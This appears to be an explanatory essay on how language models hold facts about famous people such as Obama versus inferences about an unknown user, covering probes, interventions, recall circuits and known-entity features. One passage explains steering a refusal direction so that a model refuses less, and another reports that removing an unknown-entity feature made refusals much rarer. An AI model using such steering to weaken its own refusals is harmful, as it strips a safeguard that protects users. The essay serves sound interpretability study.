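# How language models represent famous people and unknown users

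## Two ways a language model can hold information about a person

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time, and learn to do this from very large collections of writing, much of it from the web. Barack Obama, president of the United States from 2009 to 2017, appears often in that writing. Given only his name, a model will usually state his birthplace, his wife's name and the offices he held. A user, by contrast, might tell the model only that she is a night-shift nurse in Leeds, England, and that her dog is sick, when the training data contained nothing about her.

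The model holds a large stock of facts about Obama in numbers that training fixed before the conversation began, and all of these facts remain when the conversation ends. Its information about the nurse consists of the few facts she gave and whatever follows from them. It holds this information in temporary results that the computer calculates while processing her message, and none of it remains in the model afterwards.

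### How a model processes a message

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Each token has an embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, also called a vector. Tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings.

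Training sets the numbers in the embeddings and the billions of others that the model uses in later steps. Together, these numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed.

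Suppose the nurse's message reads "I'm a night-shift nurse in Leeds and my dog is sick". The model replaces each token with its embedding, which gives a row of vectors, and sends the row through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126. Every layer adds something to each vector twice. The first addition comes from attention, which carries information from one token to another. The second comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats each token on its own. If h is the vector at one token as it enters a layer, then

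h′ = h + attention output

h″ = h′ + MLP output

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (Real models also rescale the vectors between these steps.) No layer overwrites the vector, so at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. A diagram in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) shows the residual stream running upwards through the layers at one token, with attention running sideways between tokens. This design, the transformer, underlies most current chat assistants.

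An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At every token, each head uses its weights to compute three new vectors from the current one: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one token with the key at another by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, with a higher total meaning a better match. The head turns these totals into shares that sum to one, mixes the value vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream. This is how the vector at "sick" can take up information from "dog". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the output of a head as a sum over only the current and earlier positions. The vector at "nurse" can therefore carry information from "night-shift" but not from "Leeds" or "dog". The first vector that can reflect the whole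 message is the one at "sick".

The MLP in each layer consists of neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, define a neuron as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the residual stream and one that the neuron adds to the stream. The model multiplies the first vector with the incoming one and passes the product through a simple function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. With n for this number and w for the second vector, the output of the whole MLP is

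n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

over all its neurons, and a neuron whose activation is near zero contributes next to nothing.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process to get the next. Researchers can also apply this final conversion to vectors from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see how the prediction develops. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B. The token C may enter the twenty most likely continuations at layer 6 but become the most likely only at the end.

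### What stays and what goes

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns text into a prediction, including the vectors in the residual stream and the outputs of the attention heads and neurons. They depend on both the text and the weights. Barolo illustrates this with the word "bank", which has the same initial embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about depositing money. By the last layer the two vectors are very different, because attention has added information from "river" to one and from "money" to the other. In the same way, the vector at "Leeds" in the nurse's message will differ from the one at "Leeds" in a question about train times, although the same weights produced both.

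When the nurse sends a second message, the first has to stay in the input because the model's weights have not changed. The software usually keeps the keys and values it computed for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms for language models, describes this cache as working memory that normally lasts for a session. Once the cache is gone, the model is the same as it was before she wrote. A transcript may survive on the company's servers, but the next conversation starts without it unless a program adds it to the input.

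Parametric knowledge is information that training has stored in the model's weights, such as Obama's birthplace, and it is available to every user in every conversation. Augenstein (2025) uses the term this way in a keynote lecture, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, and contrasts it with knowledge that the model takes from its input. In-context information, such as the information about the nurse's dog, is present only in the text the model is processing and in the activations computed from it. Han and colleagues use parametric *memory* in a wider sense that includes activations and caches, so under their usage the dog would count as parametric for as long as the chat lasts. The narrower term is more useful for comparing Obama with the nurse because it covers only information that remains after the conversation ends.

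Locating a given fact in the weights is harder. Much of the research on factual recall points to the MLP layers, but Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the MLP neurons it studied without changing the model's predictions much. She suspects that the attention weights matter too.

Parametric knowledge also stops where the training data ends. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with training data that ended on September 30, 2024, so its weights held nothing about what Obama did in the months between. The weights also hold less about more obscure people. A known individual is a person whom the training data covers well enough for the model to recall facts from the name alone, while an unknown user is a conversational partner about whom the weights hold nothing specific. Many people fall somewhere between, such as a town councillor or the author of two academic papers. Barolo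 expects unreliable answers and confident inventions on subjects that the training data covers thinly, which include people like these.

### General knowledge applied to one person

A language model needs both weights and activations to represent either person. The facts about Obama stored in the weights have no effect until his name appears in the input tokens and the layers bring some of those facts into the activations. The nurse's sentence would be of little use without the weights to process it.

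A good reply to her would take into account that she is probably asleep at noon, so a vet's appointment straight after her shift may suit her better. It would also take into account that she can follow a medical explanation and may have ibuprofen in the house, which is safe enough for most people but can poison a dog. None of this is in her message. The model infers it using what it learned in training from text about nurses, Leeds and dogs. The user state, the part of a model's activations that carries what it has inferred about its user, is temporary, but the weights determine what goes into it. A model of the same design with random weights would also compute activations from her message, but they would contain no inference about when she sleeps.

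A model can therefore store facts about a particular person, such as Obama's birthplace, or apply general knowledge to someone described in the conversation. When a user writes that they are a night nurse in Leeds, the model can infer that they probably sleep by day, because its weights store the fact that night workers tend to. The same sentence from another night nurse in Leeds would produce the same activations in the same model.

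Some assistants save notes about a user between conversations and later insert them into the context as text, so the notes are still in-context information. Training on a user's data would make her case more like Obama's, because some information about her would then be stored in weights, either the model's own or a small additional set for that user.

### Probes and interventions

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) points out that researchers with access to a model can read all of its weights, record its activations on any prompt and change either. But the raw numbers alone do not explain how the model works. Two tools help researchers interpret them, and both work for facts about Obama and guesses about the nurse.

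A probe is a small classifier, or a regression for quantities, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world through Meta's Llama-2 models and saved the vector at the last token of each name, at every layer. They then fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from the vector. On held-out names, the formula explained about 91 percent of the variation in location for the largest model. For places in New York City, many of them obscure, the figure was 36 percent. A similar probe could probably recover the position of Leeds from the nurse's message. That would show that the model learned the city's location in training, but not that it represents the user as being there.

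The choice of probe also matters. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method by using a small MLP as the probe, which can recover information that a linear formula misses. But Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise, even where the activations do not contain the information. For Gurnee and Tegmark, the more flexible probe raised the worldwide figure for the largest model only from 91 to 93 percent.

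Even when a probe works well, the model may not use the information it detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into simpler components and compared those a probe relied on with those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Changing one group of components affected only the probe's reading, while changing another also affected the model's answers.

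To find out what information the model uses, researchers use interventions, which are deliberate changes to activations or weights made to see whether the output changes as predicted. Barez and colleagues describe a simple intervention on refusals. Researchers average the activations at one layer over prompts that the model refuses, then subtract the same layer's average over matched prompts that it answers. The result is a vector v. While the model processes a new prompt, they replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. A positive α should make refusals more frequent, and a negative α should make them less frequent. If that happens, v has some causal influence on refusing, though it may not be the whole mechanism, and the intervention may also affect other behavior.

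A change to activations ends with the run, but a change to weights persists until someone reverses it. Yona and colleagues, who study how models retrieve facts about Obama and other well-known subjects, chose reversible changes to activations to keep the two separate. There is less choice in the nurse's case because no weights are specifically about her. Editing the weights could only change what the model holds about nurses, Leeds or dogs, and would change it for every other user too.

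## What to require before calling a state a model of one person

A probe can find information in a model's activations, and an intervention can show that the model relies on it, but neither shows whether the information is about one person. Calling the information a "representation" doesn't show this either. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that machine-learning researchers use the word for almost anything that happens between a network's input and output.

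Several philosophers have proposed stricter conditions. A set written for beliefs is a good starting point, because much of what a model represents about Obama, such as that he was born in Honolulu, looks like belief.

### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four requirements, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

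*Accuracy* means that what a probe reads from the state mostly matches the facts in areas where the model should have learned them. Beliefs can explain why a model performs well only if many of them are true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but that is much harder to test. Testing accuracy requires settled facts, most of which are also easy to verify online and widely believed, so a probe may pick up one of those properties instead of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

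*Coherence* means that the readings fit together. A state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the reading. Otherwise nobody could tell what view of the world the state represents. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answer. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, so the model's probabilities for the two should add up to one. But what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as the truth, so coherence alone doesn't identify a belief either.

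*Uniformity* means that one way of decoding the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Researchers need it because they want to read the state on questions whose answers they don't know, which they can't do if every subject needs a new decoder. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

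*Use* means that the state affects the output in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then picks the newspaper, they have evidence of use. In general the test is harder, because the same true belief can help a model give an honest answer or tell a lie.

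Yetman applies only one of these four conditions, use, to representation in general. He allows that the other three may be fair conditions on belief. In his account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so supports robust behavior, and the state helps cause that behavior. Carrying information is a weaker condition than accuracy. A state that marked every true sentence false and every false one true would be useless as a belief, but it would still carry all the information about which sentences are true.

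A state can meet all four requirements without being specific to one person. For example, a model's state for "works nights in a hospital" could be accurate about the nurse in Leeds, cohere with the model's other inferences about her, take the same form in conversations about pets and pay, and affect the replies, but it could also do all of this for every other night nurse.

### Can the state be wrong about her?

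Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for representation: information, use and misrepresentation. A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information. To test use, researchers remove that information, leave everything else unchanged, and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. If a model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent after a singular subject, removing the information about grammatical number should make "is" and "are" about equally likely. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence of use, because tense is unrelated to number. Harding calls the requirement to leave other properties unchanged the control condition, and admits that real experiments can only approximate it.

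Misrepresentation means the state can be wrong. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. If it does so because it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, correcting that one classification should make BERT rate the sentence as more acceptable.

The other sources disagree about this criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein find it redundant for beliefs, since anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Yetman rejects it because he doubts that misrepresentation by itself explains failure. For a driver who stays on the highways, a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right works as well as a perfect map. He also rejects Harding's practice of tying each representation to one task, because a map should help to explain trips between any two points in the city. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins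 Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps the criterion. Its example is a network that compares faces and wrongly registers two expressions as the same. That error may help to explain why the network gives the wrong label.

The requirement that a state can misrepresent its subject seems worth keeping for a model of one person. Suppose the nurse has just moved to day shifts, but the model's state still includes working nights. The state is now wrong if it is about her, but not if it is only about whoever works nights in Leeds and has a sick dog, because she no longer fits that description.

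### One person, or whoever fits the description

Philosophers make the same distinction between kinds of thought. In an example from *The Singularity of Singular Thought* (Crane, 2011), a man notices that his wallet is missing and thinks "someone stole my wallet". This thought would be true no matter who stole it, even if it was a team of thieves. He then sees a man leaving in a suspicious way and thinks "that man stole my wallet". Only the second thought is singular, meaning that it is meant to pick out one particular person. A term can be general even if it fits only one thing, as "natural satellite of the earth" fits only the moon.

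Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply the distinction to an imaginary credit-scoring system that turns down a woman called Lucie for a mortgage. The system has received a long list of properties, C. Its output might mean "something satisfying C is high risk", which is about Lucie only if she has every property on the list. Or it might mean "Lucie is high risk". For the second reading, they borrow the idea of a mental file, a store of information that a thinker gathers from one object. The file is Lucie's because it is connected to her, so it remains about her even if everything in it is false.

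If two night nurses in Leeds send the same message, and so produce the same activations, they share an attribute profile, which is a list of general properties that many people can have in common. Anything the profile implies about one nurse, it also implies about the other. More detail would make such a coincidence less likely but could never rule it out. *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound* (Bayne, 2005) discusses this difficulty as the problem of duplication. A state about only one of the nurses therefore needs something beyond the profile.

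Good predictions don't show that a model has more than a profile of a person. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey participants and had them answer 55 of the survey's questions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the profile raised the average correlation with a person's real answers from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 81 percent of the people, the model's answers were closer to the center of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. Among real members of a group, the figure is about 50 percent. Guessing near the center is sensible for anyone who knows only a person's age, education and similar facts, so a model can get a decent average score without representing the individual.

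Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with simulated conversations based on them. The 81 percent fell to 32 percent, but the correlation also fell, to 0.539 for conversations about careers and 0.574 for those about investments. GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group's without getting closer to the person's.

*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) sets a stricter standard for simulated people. A resident who distrusts the authorities may ignore a flood warning from the city but leave at once when a neighbor knocks. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that a simulation built on fixed profiles cannot reproduce how a person's responses differ from what is typical of the group, however detailed the profiles are. Their criterion concerns behavior, though, and in one way it is too strict for deciding whether a state is a model of one person, because someone can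 have a particular neighbor in mind and still predict her behavior badly.

A state inside a model can also meet Harding's first two criteria and still be a profile rather than a model of one person. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method for reading a model's state about its user and changing that state to steer the model. The state consists of 13 attributes, including interaction style and trust in AI, and any number of users could share the same values for all of them.

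### Five questions

The following working list draws on these sources and adds what the case of a single person requires. It is not a published standard.

1. Does the state carry more than the surface text gives away?
2. Does the model use it?
3. Is it specific to one person?
4. Is it the same state when different cues pick out the person?
5. What connects it to the actual person?

The usual measure of information is mutual information,

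I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. If half the users in a group are over forty, there is one bit of uncertainty about each user's age group, and activations that settle it every time carry one bit. But a model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text, so by this measure they can never carry more about the user than the full text does. What they can do is make the information easier to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore measure how much a probe can get from the activations beyond what it gets from a simpler baseline. For the nurse, the baseline is the text floor, the accuracy that simple features of the input reach without the activations. A probe that detects her occupation shows little if she wrote the word "nurse". Obama's name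 gives away less, though the spelling of a name often hints at where someone comes from.

A probe may also compute information that the model itself doesn't represent. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. In principle, a probe could recover the moves from the activations and compute the position of the pieces, even if the model never represented the board. Interventions guard against this, and they are also a harder test to pass. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) found that the models it examined met several conditions for having concepts but failed the causal ones.

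A state is specific to the extent that changing it affects what the model says about one person but not about others. Specificity applies Harding's control condition to people instead of properties. For Obama, researchers can check whether answers about other presidents stay the same. The nurse's case needs more care, because changing the activations in her conversation can't affect anyone else's, so any state would appear specific. A fair test puts a second person with the same profile into the same conversation.

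Different cues can lead a thinker to treat one person as two. *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* (2025) describes a man who has one mental file for a person he sees on television and another for a person he meets on a train, without realizing they are the same. A model could likewise keep what it associates with "Barack Obama" apart from what it associates with "the 44th president". Coherence and uniformity come close to covering this, but they concern sentences and subjects, and neither requires two cues for one person to lead to the same state.

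A state could pass all these tests even if the person it seems to represent doesn't exist. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier introduced the name "Vulcan" for a supposed planet between Mercury and the sun. No such planet exists. Crane argues that thoughts about Vulcan were still singular, though the more common view is that a singular thought needs a real object. Similarly, a novelist could invent the night nurse and type her message, and the activations would be the same as if a real nurse had typed it. Probes and interventions can't detect the difference, so answering the last question also requires evidence about where the information came from. Theories of reference disagree about which kinds of connection to a person make a state about that person.

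| Question | Obama: pass | Obama: failure | Nurse: pass | Nurse: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than the text? | The state carries his birthplace | It carries only what the spelling of his name suggests | It predicts her age group better than her words alone do | It carries only "nurse", which she wrote |
| Used? | Changing the stored birthplace changes answers that depend on it | Only the probe's reading changes | Changing "works nights" to "works days" changes the vet appointment the model suggests | Only the probe's reading changes |
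| Specific? | Answers about Joe Biden stay the same | Answers about other presidents change too | Advice for a second night nurse in the chat stays the same | Advice for both nurses changes |
| Same across cues? | A change made at his name carries over to "the 44th president" | The old answer returns with the new cue | A change made at "I" carries over to "the nurse with the sick dog" | The model treats the two cues as two people |
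| Connected? | The information comes from texts about him | It comes from texts about a namesake | It comes from what she wrote about herself | It comes only from texts about other nurses, or she doesn't exist |

The table doesn't specify how strong a result has to be. Herrmann and Levinstein give no cut-off for their requirements, and Harding lets the threshold depend on what researchers want to explain. A tester can check hundreds of recorded facts about Obama, but the nurse has supplied only three or four. A threshold set for Obama might be too high for a model of any unknown user to meet, while a lower one set for the nurse might allow an ordinary profile to pass as a model of one person.

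## How a model recognises a famous name and recalls facts about its bearer

Researchers can trace how a model recalls a fact about a famous person, from the name in the prompt to the word in the answer. For example, the retired basketball player Michael Jordan was born in New York. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan was born in the city of", the model has to predict "New York" from the vector at the last token, "of". That vector contains nothing about Jordan when it enters the first layer. Studies of factual recall call Jordan the subject, "was born in the city of" the relation and New York the attribute.

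### From the name to the answer

The standard account of this process comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small by today's standards, on about 1,200 prompts each that the models completed correctly. Applied to Jordan, the account has three steps:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs add many pieces of information about Jordan to the vector at "Jordan", the last token of his name.
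2. Attention carries the relation to the vector at the final token.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the final token look back at "Jordan" and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

In this prompt, the first step happens before the model has any information about the question. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Jordan" is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for his birthplace or his height. The model adds information about his sport, teams and birthplace to that vector, and selects the relevant fact later.

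Geva and colleagues traced the flow of information by blocking attention between chosen tokens. They set the match score for two tokens to minus infinity in every head of a layer, so that nothing could pass between them in that layer. Information can still get through in a neighboring layer, so they blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2, which has 48, and five at a time in GPT-J, which has 28. Blocking attention from the final token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the final token before information about the subject does.

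To see what the vector at the end of a name contains, researchers applied the logit lens to it and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. In the later layers, almost half of these tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". When they used the average of the name's initial embeddings instead, the share was only 4 percent for GPT-2 and 11.5 percent for GPT-J, so most of the information must come from the layers. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share of related tokens by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30 percent. The measure is rough because it counts related words instead of facts and the logit lens only approximates what a vector holds.

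For 68 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the model's answer was the top-ranked word in the output of at least one attention layer at the final token, which is evidence for the third step. The same word ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the subject, so the heads did more than pass on that vector's top-ranked word. In 30 percent of these extractions, a head's own weights also linked the name to the answer, which supports Augenstein's suspicion that attention weights store some facts too.

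### Several weak contributions

In this account, the relation works like a query that returns one matching fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. Several components each favor a range of words, and the correct answer scores highest because their contributions to it add up.

Some attention heads read mostly from the subject and favor words associated with it, whatever the question. One such head still pushes for "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Others read mostly from the relation and would favor many cities for any person's birthplace. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs also raise words of the right type. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The residual stream is a running sum, so, apart from some rescaling,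 the score is a sum too:

score(New York) = subject heads + relation heads + mixed heads + MLPs + other contributions

The following made-up numbers, for two of these components, show how a word can win without being the first choice of either.

| Word | Subject heads | Relation heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| basketball | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Chicago is both a city and a word associated with Jordan, who played there for most of his career. If recall is additive, a model should be more likely to answer "Chicago" by mistake than "Paris".

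Chughtai and colleagues agree with the earlier account that the model first enriches the name, but they disagree about what happens next. This affects how to interpret experiments. If the answer is a sum of contributions, disabling one head may only shrink the answer's lead over the alternatives, even if that head contributes to recall. Finding "basketball" in a head's output also doesn't show that the model is answering a question about sport.

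### What newer models show

The outline has held up, though work on other models has changed some details. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the standard account, with additive recall as one of several refinements.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, repeated the blocking experiments on three multilingual models. Information about the subject again reached the final token late, but the other words mattered throughout the layers rather than only in the earlier ones. In two of the models, MLPs also did much of the extraction. The team then inserted the final-token vector from an English prompt into a run in another language. They concluded that the vectors for subject and relation depend little on language, but that the extraction of the answer does depend on it. Much of the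 information a model adds at "Michael Jordan" should therefore also be available when the question is in Spanish.

Recent work has made it less clear where the facts are stored. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first froze the vector at the name after a given layer and fed that same vector to all later layers. On average, the models could still answer with the vector frozen at about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3. To find layers that recall didn't need, they then replaced the vectors at Merkel's name with vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates.

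Recalling nearly every fact required more than one layer. A third of the routes in Llama and 79 percent of those in Qwen3 skipped at least one layer. About four facts in five also had a backup route, usually longer and running through deeper layers, though it is unclear whether the models use these routes when researchers don't intervene. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view of facts as stored in specific MLP layers is misleading. Their result also complicates model editing, in which researchers change selected weights to make a model state a different fact.

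The researchers also tried to read the person's full name from the vectors along each main route, but succeeded for only 13 percent of the routes in Llama and 9 percent in Qwen3. A vector can apparently supply Merkel's mother tongue without containing her name in a form that this method can detect. A search for a "Merkel" state separate from the facts about her may therefore find nothing, even when the model recalls those facts correctly.

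Many facts about people also change over time. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four models with about eight billion parameters each prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The year comes before the name, so the vector at the name can depend on the year. When the researchers moved that vector from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another, the model became more likely to give the first year's answer and less likely to give the second's, while the likelihood of other years' answers hardly changed. A general shift for the year, estimated from other subjects, produced at most about a quarter of this effect.

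The model's state at Ronaldo's name therefore partly represents Ronaldo in 2010, and the weights alone do not determine it. Niwa and colleagues found a second route, in which information about the year goes directly to the final token and later MLPs make the matching answer more likely. The contributions of the two routes add together, as expected from the additive account.

### Recognizing a name

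All of these experiments used facts that the models could recall. If a user asks about Wilson Brown, a basketball player invented by researchers, the model has no facts to recall, and a good model's answer should make that clear. To do this, the model needs some signal that the name is unfamiliar.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a very large set. These vectors, often called features, tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons because many are active only for one recognizable kind of input.

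The team asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then gave every feature the score

s = f(known) − f(unknown)

where each f is the share of names in that group for which the feature is active at the last token. A feature that responds to every known name and to no unknown one scores 1. For features that detect unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. To find general features, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types of item, and the best were in the middle layers. One feature responded to Michael Jordan, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and a film called *20 Angry Men*.

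A known-entity feature indicates that the model can probably recall something about a name. It does not represent Jordan, since a city or a film also activates it. In this it is unlike an entity cell, which is a single neuron that responds to one entity.

The features also affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown items, and it declined to answer some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined almost all of them, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the unknown-entity feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

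The third step of recall is part of the explanation. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the heads that extract facts attend less to the name, and strengthening the known-entity feature made them attend more. These interventions were large, each adding a vector about twice as long as the one it was added to. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

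In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online interpretability articles. They asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays and, in a separate prompt, which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. The model answered "Basketball" for Jordan and apologized when asked about Batkin.

By their account, the model declines to answer by default. Any question to the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate known-entity features, and these suppress the "can't answer" group. Batkin's name does not trigger this suppression, so the model apologises and declines.

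The researchers tested this by changing the features. When they turned up the known-entity features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in some cases chess. When they turned down the corresponding features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". However, turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, which did not fit their explanation. The changes also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

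### A familiar name without the facts

If recognition and recall are partly separate, one can succeed while the other fails. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, and suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

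A question about a familiar person can therefore pass the check even if the model lacks the particular fact, and the model then produces a plausible answer. Neither an active known-entity feature nor a fluent answer is enough to show that a model has a particular fact about a person, so each fact needs checking separately.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a similar gap in small models. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62 percent of questions about well-known facts, 33 percent about obscure ones, and 19.5 percent about events after its training data ended. It declined 147 questions, all about the later events, many of which Kazei had included to provoke refusals. It never declined a question about an obscure fact. When asked who won best actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, for example, it confidently named the wrong actor (the winner was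 Rod Steiger).

Kazei then looked for a direction in the activations that separates refusals from wrong answers. A probe predicted which would occur 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of several baselines that used only the question. Pushing the activations towards refusal made most wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of these became actual refusals. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the correct answers intact. The direction seems to control whether the model attempts an answer, while the facts come from elsewhere. Kazei found no single feature for making things up. Made-up answers may just be what ordinary recall produces when the fact is missing.

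Models can also fail to indicate that a name is unfamiliar, even when their activations show it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that a family of Polish language models wrote "I don't know" twice in 2,520 answers, although their activations separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly.

### How well known a person has to be

Models are more likely to invent information about subjects that are rare in their training data, as Barolo expects. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats this as well established, citing 2023 studies by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues, among others.

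In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, programs and other entities. Each question gave the name with a short description, such as a person's job and field. A model counted as recognizing the entity if it stated at least one specific, correct fact that was neither in the description nor easy to guess from it. An entity's score is the share of the 36 models that recognized it.

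| People | Average share of models that recognized them |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, AI researchers | 1.00 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Putnam Fellows (top scorers in a North American mathematics contest) | 0.34 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalists | 0.12 |
| Listed authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| Listed authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
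| Invented people | 0.02 or less |

Li and Shi had no access to the training data, so the scores measure a person's presence in it only indirectly. Citation counts explained about a fifth of the variation in researchers' scores. Having one's name attached to a particular piece of work, such as a widely used method or a prize-winning paper, helped more. Being on a long list of contributors helped very little, even when the project was famous. For independent software developers, models were more likely to recognise the tool than the person who made it.

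The test requires only one fact, so a score of 1.00 shows that every model can recall something about Hinton, but not how much. The order of the question can also matter, since a model that completes a fact when given a person's name may fail to supply the name when given the fact.

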